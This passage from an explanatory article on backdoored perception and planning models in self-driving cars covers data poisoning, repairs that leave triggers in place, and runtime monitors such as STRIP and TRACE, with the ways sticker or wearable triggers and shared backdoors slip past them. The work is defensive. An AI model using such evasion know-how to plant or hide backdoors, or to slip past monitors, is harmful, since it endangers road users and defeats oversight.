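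The paper presents this as a risk to connected cars and estimates a 13% probability that the poison would affect a vehicle's decision-making, compared with 4% without the generator. That estimate depends partly on weights that the researchers assigned by hand to the links between vehicle functions. The objects came from ModelNet, a library of computer-aided designs, and the attack lowered accuracy without planting a trigger. The experiment therefore shows that generated data doesn't reliably clean a point-cloud dataset, but it doesn't show how augmentation affects a backdoor in a lidar detector.

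Ordinary augmentation could help a backdoor succeed on real roads, where its trigger has to work under many conditions. Rotating, darkening and resizing a photograph of a stickered sign shows the network the same sticker at different angles, brightnesses and sizes.

### Three ways to repair a finished model

A carmaker that buys a model may never see its training data, in which case it can only try to repair the model. The toy sign reader, which outputs "stop" when $s=w\cdot x+vz$ is positive, shows what each repair does. In the earlier example, a stop sign's shape and colour contribute $+4$ to $s$, and the sticker's weight is $v=-10$.

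Fine-tuning continues the training on clean photographs. In the toy model this cannot remove the backdoor, because $z=0$ on every clean photograph and the loss there doesn't depend on $v$:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\,z=0$$

Training moves $w$ and leaves $v$ at $-10$. In a real network the two tasks share weights, so fine-tuning usually disturbs the backdoor somewhat, as retraining on Swedish signs did. Abbasi and colleagues report that backdoors planted by editing the weights directly can survive both fine-tuning and the compression that fits a model onto smaller hardware. This is a problem for a carmaker that distrusts its supplier, because the supplier is best placed to edit the weights.

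Pruning deletes parts of the network. Gu and colleagues found neurons that responded only to the trigger, and deleting those should remove the backdoor, much like setting $v$ to zero. Chen and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Liu and colleagues in 2018, that deletes neurons that stay inactive on trusted clean pictures until accuracy has dropped as far as the developer will accept, and then fine-tunes what remains. In a driving model, this could delete neurons needed for rare cases, because a neuron that responds only to snow-covered signs, or to a person in a wheelchair, would also stay inactive on a few thousand ordinary street scenes. A test on similar scenes wouldn't show the damage.

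Unlearning trains the model to ignore the trigger. The developer pastes the trigger onto images of stop signs, labels them "stop" and continues training. These images have $z=1$, so training can change $v$, and the toy model reads the example sign correctly once $v$ rises above $-4$. But at $v=-3$, if a dirty or distant stop sign with the trigger gets only $+2$ from its shape and colour, the model would still score it $-1$ and read it as "speed limit". Unlearning with clear, close photographs might therefore leave a backdoor that works at long range.

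The developer needs the trigger to do this, and usually has to reconstruct it from the weights. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that older reconstruction tools often produce features of the target class, such as a face, instead of the trigger. Its method searches for a change that pushes a picture away from its own class, in any direction, which avoids a separate search for each of the 43 classes of traffic sign. It then compares the suspect model with a small one trained on trusted data, to screen out features that any model would learn. The researchers tested the method on digits, faces and German traffic signs, and report that it detected all six kinds of backdoor they tried. They chose the six attacks themselves, and the method needs enough trusted pictures to train the second model.

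With any repair method, a developer who doesn't know the real trigger can measure the repaired model's clean accuracy but not its attack success rate, so a failed repair can look like a successful one. If the poison stays in the dataset, a carmaker that repairs its sign reader and later retrains it on the same photographs may also plant the backdoor again. Removing the poisoned examples and training from scratch, as Tran and colleagues do, avoids this only if the filter finds nearly all of them.

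### Detectors, planners and models that answer in text

Almost all of these defences were built for models that give each picture one label. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that they don't automatically work for object detectors or for models that label every pixel, because both must handle objects of many sizes and locate each one.

Activation clustering is hard to apply to object detectors because it compares all the pictures with the same label, and a street scene may contain 30 objects and have no single label. A developer could apply the method to each detected object separately. But if an attacker makes a detector overlook cyclists by deleting their boxes from the training data, those cyclists have no label and the method will miss them. Searching the finished model looks more promising, since trigger reconstruction did as well on object detectors as on image classifiers in the TrojAI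 trials.

These defences are harder to apply to planners. The recorded driving is its own label, so a clean-up method can't look for labels that seem wrong. Combining the outputs of several models can also fail. If 25 models steer left around a parked lorry and 25 steer right, the average path goes straight into it. The models could instead vote on a short list of actions, such as "brake" or "continue", but the certificate would then apply only to that choice and not to the steering.

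Researchers have tested few defences on planners, and the two they tried against the passing-car trigger mostly failed. Conventional controllers are easier to defend, as *BADControl* showed with robust optimisation.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists backdoor attacks on perception, planning and physical action, and warns that errors in perception carry through to everything that depends on it. It singles out the image encoders that many vision-language models share. An encoder turns a picture into numbers before the language part of the model processes it, and developers normally download one ready-made. If someone poisoned the encoder's training data, a carmaker could filter all its driving recordings and find nothing, because the poison was never in them.

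The carmaker could still try to repair the encoder, but pruning or unlearning would have to preserve everything the driving model uses it for. Voting looks impractical for these models because a car's computer can't hold 50 copies of a model with billions of weights. Also, 50 differently worded descriptions of a junction can't be counted like votes for "stop".

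## Monitoring vehicles and models in operation

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure that cleaning or repair has worked, so a poisoned model may still reach the road. During an attack there, the trigger is in front of the camera, which gives the defender an advantage that was missing in testing. A runtime monitor separately checks a model's inputs, outputs or effects while the vehicle operates. To catch a backdoor, it needs information that doesn't come from the poisoned model, such as a radar distance or a surveyor's map.

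### Blending the picture with others

The best-known input check relies on a trigger's ability to dominate a model's answer. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming picture with several clean ones and runs the model on every blend. When a plain stop sign is blended with a roundabout sign, the model usually splits its scores between several signs. But if a yellow square makes the model answer "speed limit" whatever else is in the picture, the "speed limit" score stays high in every blend.

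STRIP measures this with entropy. For $N$ blends and $M$ kinds of sign, with $y_{n,i}$ as the probability that the model gives to sign $i$ in blend $n$, the score is

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

A blend adds 0 to the sum if the model gives one sign a probability of 1, and adds 1 if the model splits its probability equally between two signs. The method flags a picture if its $H$ falls below a threshold. The developer sets this threshold using only clean pictures, for example at the score that only 1% of them fall below, so the method needs no example of the trigger.

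STRIP depends on the trigger working on almost any picture. Gao and colleagues accept that it appears ineffective against triggers that work only on certain classes. A sticker that affects only stop signs would be one such trigger. When they tested a trigger of this kind, clean and triggered pictures did differ in entropy, but a defender would need some triggered pictures to use the difference.

STRIP has also done much worse with real objects than with digital patches. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested it on face-recognition models triggered by things people wore, such as sunglasses. These objects are less visible after blending, so the model's answers vary as they would for a clean picture. *IDEA* (2026) reports a similar gap between kinds of trigger for AI agents that operate computer screens.

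| Input | Trigger | False-alarm rate | Triggered inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | Digital patch | 0.5% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | Small digital square | 1% | 98% |
| Faces | Real objects | 5% (setting) | 11–41% |
| Computer screens | Patch | 1.1% | 94% |
| Computer screens | Other triggers | 1% (target) | 17% at most |

On the sign reader, STRIP needed only ten blends and added about 6 milliseconds to the model's usual 4.6. But the network was small, and its images measured 32 by 32 pixels. *BeniFul* (2024) lists 100 model runs per input for STRIP, which would be a heavy load for a large detector with several cameras.

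Object detectors are harder to check because they give many answers for each picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, tested STRIP on a detector of artificially composed traffic signs, where its average AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Their method, TRACE, scored 0.91. It blends different backgrounds into the picture, because the detector's score for a false object created by a trigger changes less across backgrounds than its score for a real one. To find triggers that hide objects, TRACE pastes a small stop sign at many positions and checks where the detector misses it.

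TRACE can flag genuine stop signs as suspicious because they all look alike, which makes their scores as steady as a trigger's. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare each suspicious object with reference pictures of the class the detector assigned to it, and clear the object if it matches. A stop sign misread as a speed limit sign should fail this comparison and remain suspicious.

### Why a trigger can pass as normal

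Another kind of input check looks for what researchers call out-of-distribution inputs, which here are pictures unlike the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish this check from two others. One tests whether the vehicle is operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the other looks for signs of error inside the model or in its output. They built all three for a model that finds runways in pictures taken during landing.

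Their out-of-distribution check measures a picture's brightness, saturation, edges and overall variety of pixel values. Fog changes these a lot, but a sticky note hardly does. If the note covers 100 pixels of a two-megapixel street scene, it changes 0.005% of the picture. More elaborate detectors look for unfamiliar content, but *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) points out that triggers usually change pixels and leave a picture's meaning alone. (It reports that its own detector nevertheless does well against them.)

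A detector that learns what is normal from the poisoned training set may treat yellow squares on stop signs as normal. The runway model's internal check has a similar weakness, because it learns from predictions that match the training labels. If those labels are false, the check counts the backdoor's answers as correct. Both checks need reference data that the attacker couldn't alter.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, show how much outside information can help with ordinary errors. Their detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. Three standard out-of-distribution methods for rejecting risky pictures raised this to only 65.1% to 65.5% among the pictures they accepted. A monitor that compared the detector's internal activity with that of a separately trained vision model raised it to 84.5%. All four methods used a threshold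 set for a 5% false-alarm rate. None of the pictures contained planted triggers, and the monitor was trained on labels showing which people the detector had missed. If an attacker had deleted some people from those labels, the monitor could have learnt to accept the misses.

A second model can carry the same backdoor. *SpecGuard* (2026), which compares a large language model with a smaller one, identifies this as the serious case in which its alarm can fail.

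### Checking the camera against other evidence

Data from sensors that measure different things can conflict with the output of a poisoned camera model. *Security in Collaborative Driving* (2026) describes cameras as good at recognising objects but weak in poor light, lidar as accurate about distance in any light, and radar as reliable in bad weather. Maps and radio messages from other vehicles add information from beyond the car's own sensors.

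| Evidence | Error it can expose | What it leaves open | What must be independent of the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second camera model | A misread sign | Most things in poor light | Its training data |
| Lidar | A missing or invented solid object | Words and numbers on a sign | The software that interprets the distances |
| Radar | A missing vehicle or a wrong speed | Fine shapes | The software that interprets the echoes |
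| Map | A sign that doesn't belong there | Recent and temporary changes | The source of its updates |
| Messages from other vehicles | A missing object that another car can see | Whether the sender is honest | The sender's own model |

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a junction. The map lists a stop sign there, but someone has put a yellow square on the sign and the camera model classifies it as a speed limit sign. The map gives the sign's position in advance, so the car doesn't have to rely on the camera to know where to stop. Braking gently at 2 m/s², it needs 48 metres to stop. If it follows the more cautious source, it starts to brake at that distance and the backdoor doesn't prevent it from stopping. The car must know its position accurately enough to distinguish this sign from one on a side road.

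Now suppose the council removed the stop sign last month, gave this road priority and put up a speed-limit sign. The camera model is right and the map is out of date, but they disagree in exactly the same way as before. A car that follows the cautious rule will stop where the driver behind has no reason to expect it. Lidar might show which is right at close range, since stop signs are octagonal and European speed-limit signs are round. Checking for a stop line on the road would also help, provided the council had removed the old one.

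Many manufacturers would want to correct the map using their cars' readings. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) simulates this for traffic signs, with cars that sometimes miss a sign, misplace it or misread it. Combining reports works well against independent errors. If each car misreads a sign 5% of the time, a majority of nine cars will be wrong about once in 30,000 votes. But if all nine have a backdoor that works 90% of the time, the majority will be wrong about a triggered sign 99.9% of the time. The manufacturer would then delete the stop sign from the map, removing the evidence that contradicted the cameras. It could avoid this by requiring a surveyor or the road authority to confirm the removal of any stop sign.

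Messages from nearby cars raise the same problem if the cars share a model, and the messages also need their own checks. The *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) distinguishes the plausibility of one sender's messages from consistency between senders. A car that reports moving 200 metres in a tenth of a second fails the plausibility check, and one that reports an obstacle where three others report clear road fails the consistency check. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) cautions that a single failed plausibility check probably doesn't prove misbehaviour. The car may still have to act on that failure within a fraction of a second.

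### A simple controller that can overrule the planner

A car can also limit what a learned planner is allowed to do. Engineers place a much simpler controller between the planner and the brakes, and let it take over when the planner's command would leave too little room to stop. For a stationary obstacle at distance $d$, the condition for leaving the planner in charge is

$$d>v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

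Here $v$ is the car's speed, $\tau$ the delay before the brakes act and $b$ the braking the road allows. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², the limit is 23 metres. The rule is short enough for engineers to prove that the car will always be able to stop in time, provided the obstacle doesn't move towards it and the figures for distance, delay and braking are right.

Such a controller could have braked for the delivery rider who vanished from *BadDreamer*'s forecast, because lidar would still have measured the distance to him. It would have failed if it had taken its distances from the poisoned forecast instead. In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that when engineers use a learned prediction model as the safety checker, an unsafe action appears certified if the model is wrong.

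The rule covers little beyond collisions with things the sensors can measure. It wouldn't stop a car from doing 70 km/h in a 20 zone while the road ahead was clear, or from running a stop sign until another vehicle came into view. Broader checks also miss unsafe behavior. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which tests monitors for driving models that write out their reasoning, the baseline safety monitors flagged between none and four of nine unsafe cases.

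Needless braking is harder to prevent, because the controller exists to allow braking. Suppose a trigger makes a car brake as hard as it can at 110 km/h, with another car one second, or 31 metres, behind. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars will collide, because stopping in time would require a gap of 46 metres. Engineers could restrict hard braking when lidar and radar both show a clear road, but this could delay the response to a hazard that only the camera recognises, such as a red light.

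### A false alarm every 2.8 hours

Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on one clean frame in 100,000, and the camera takes ten frames a second. The average time between false alarms is

$$\frac{100{,}000}{10}=10{,}000\ \text{seconds}\approx 2.8\ \text{hours}$$

A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would produce 36,000 false alarms daily. At 0.5%, the lowest false-alarm rate in the STRIP table, a car that checked every frame would have a false alarm every 20 seconds.

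Tests on a few thousand pictures can't establish a false-alarm rate as low as one in 100,000. That would take about 300,000 independent clean frames with no false alarms. A stricter threshold also lets more triggered pictures through. If TRACE's scores for clean and triggered pictures follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUC implies that it would catch about 35% of triggered pictures at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only about 1% at a rate of one in 100,000.

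The monitor could wait for two alarms in a row, but errors in successive frames aren't independent, because an odd-looking sign stays in view for many frames. If half of all false alarms lasted into the next frame, waiting would lengthen the interval between false alarms from 2.8 hours to about 5.6, rather than to the decades expected if errors were independent.

The effect of these alarms depends on what the car does next. If it pulled over every time, it would make about two unnecessary stops on a six-hour journey. Handing control to a driver is less disruptive, but a distracted driver might need five seconds to take over, and a car at 110 km/h covers 153 metres in that time. Drivers who have had many false alarms may also stop taking alarms seriously, a problem Zimmermann and colleagues call alarm fatigue.

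The mildest response is to ignore the suspect reading and keep to the last speed limit that other evidence supported. This works for speed signs, but if the car may have detected a pedestrian, it has to slow down while it gathers more evidence. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) contrasts reading a 20 sign as 70 with the less serious error of reading a school-crossing sign as a cycle-crossing sign, which still calls for caution. A sensible monitor would therefore require more evidence for a reading that lets the car go faster.

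Attackers can also exploit strong responses. If a yellow square makes every monitored car stop in its lane, anyone with a sticky note can block a road, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

### How long a rare trigger stays hidden

A single car can't tell a rare backdoor from a rare mistake, but a manufacturer can look for the same mistake across its fleet. Each car could save a few seconds of sensor data when the camera contradicts the map, or when the simple controller overrules the planner. If the fleet meets the trigger $\lambda$ times a day, the cars record and send a share $r$ of the resulting errors, and engineers need $k$ similar reports to notice a pattern, the average wait is

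$$T=\frac{k}{\lambda r}$$

The first warning of a backdoor may come when something resembling its trigger sets it off by accident. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* calls such accidents inevitable for any backdoor in open-world use. Suppose one happens every 100 million kilometres. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 40 kilometres a day would then have one such error every 25 days. If the cars report one error in ten and engineers need three reports to notice the pattern, the backdoor would stay hidden for about two years.

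Staged release, in which a new model goes to a few cars first, does little to shorten this delay, because a thousand cars would encounter that trigger about once in seven years. The early stage can expose common faults and limits the number of cars at risk while it lasts, but an attacker can wait for the full release.

If an attacker puts the trigger at a busy junction, reports arrive much faster. With 450 misreadings an hour and one in ten reported, the third report comes after about four minutes. By then about 30 cars have misread the sign, and if engineers take two hours to understand the reports and send out a block, another 900 will misread it. Grouping reports by place would help engineers find these three among the day's 36,000 false alarms, but someone still has to look at the pictures because a bent sign can also produce a cluster.

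The manufacturer can then roll back to an earlier version of the model. This removes the backdoor only if the earlier version doesn't have it, and successive versions often share most of their training data. Provenance records would show the last version trained without the suspect examples. That version may be so old that it has faults engineers have since fixed, so it could be safer to switch off one function until a clean model is ready. Cars that are offline would keep the poisoned model until they reconnected.

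Other manufacturers may have bought labels from the same contractor, so an incident report should identify the source of the data as well as the faulty model. Unlearning requires examples of the trigger, which the logged pictures supply.

People should relabel those pictures before anyone uses them for training. If the poisoned model labels them, it will mark the stickered stop sign "speed limit", and the next version will learn the same error. Liu and colleagues' survey of world models describes a similar last phase of a backdoor, in which the system stores the result of an attack as legitimate experience.
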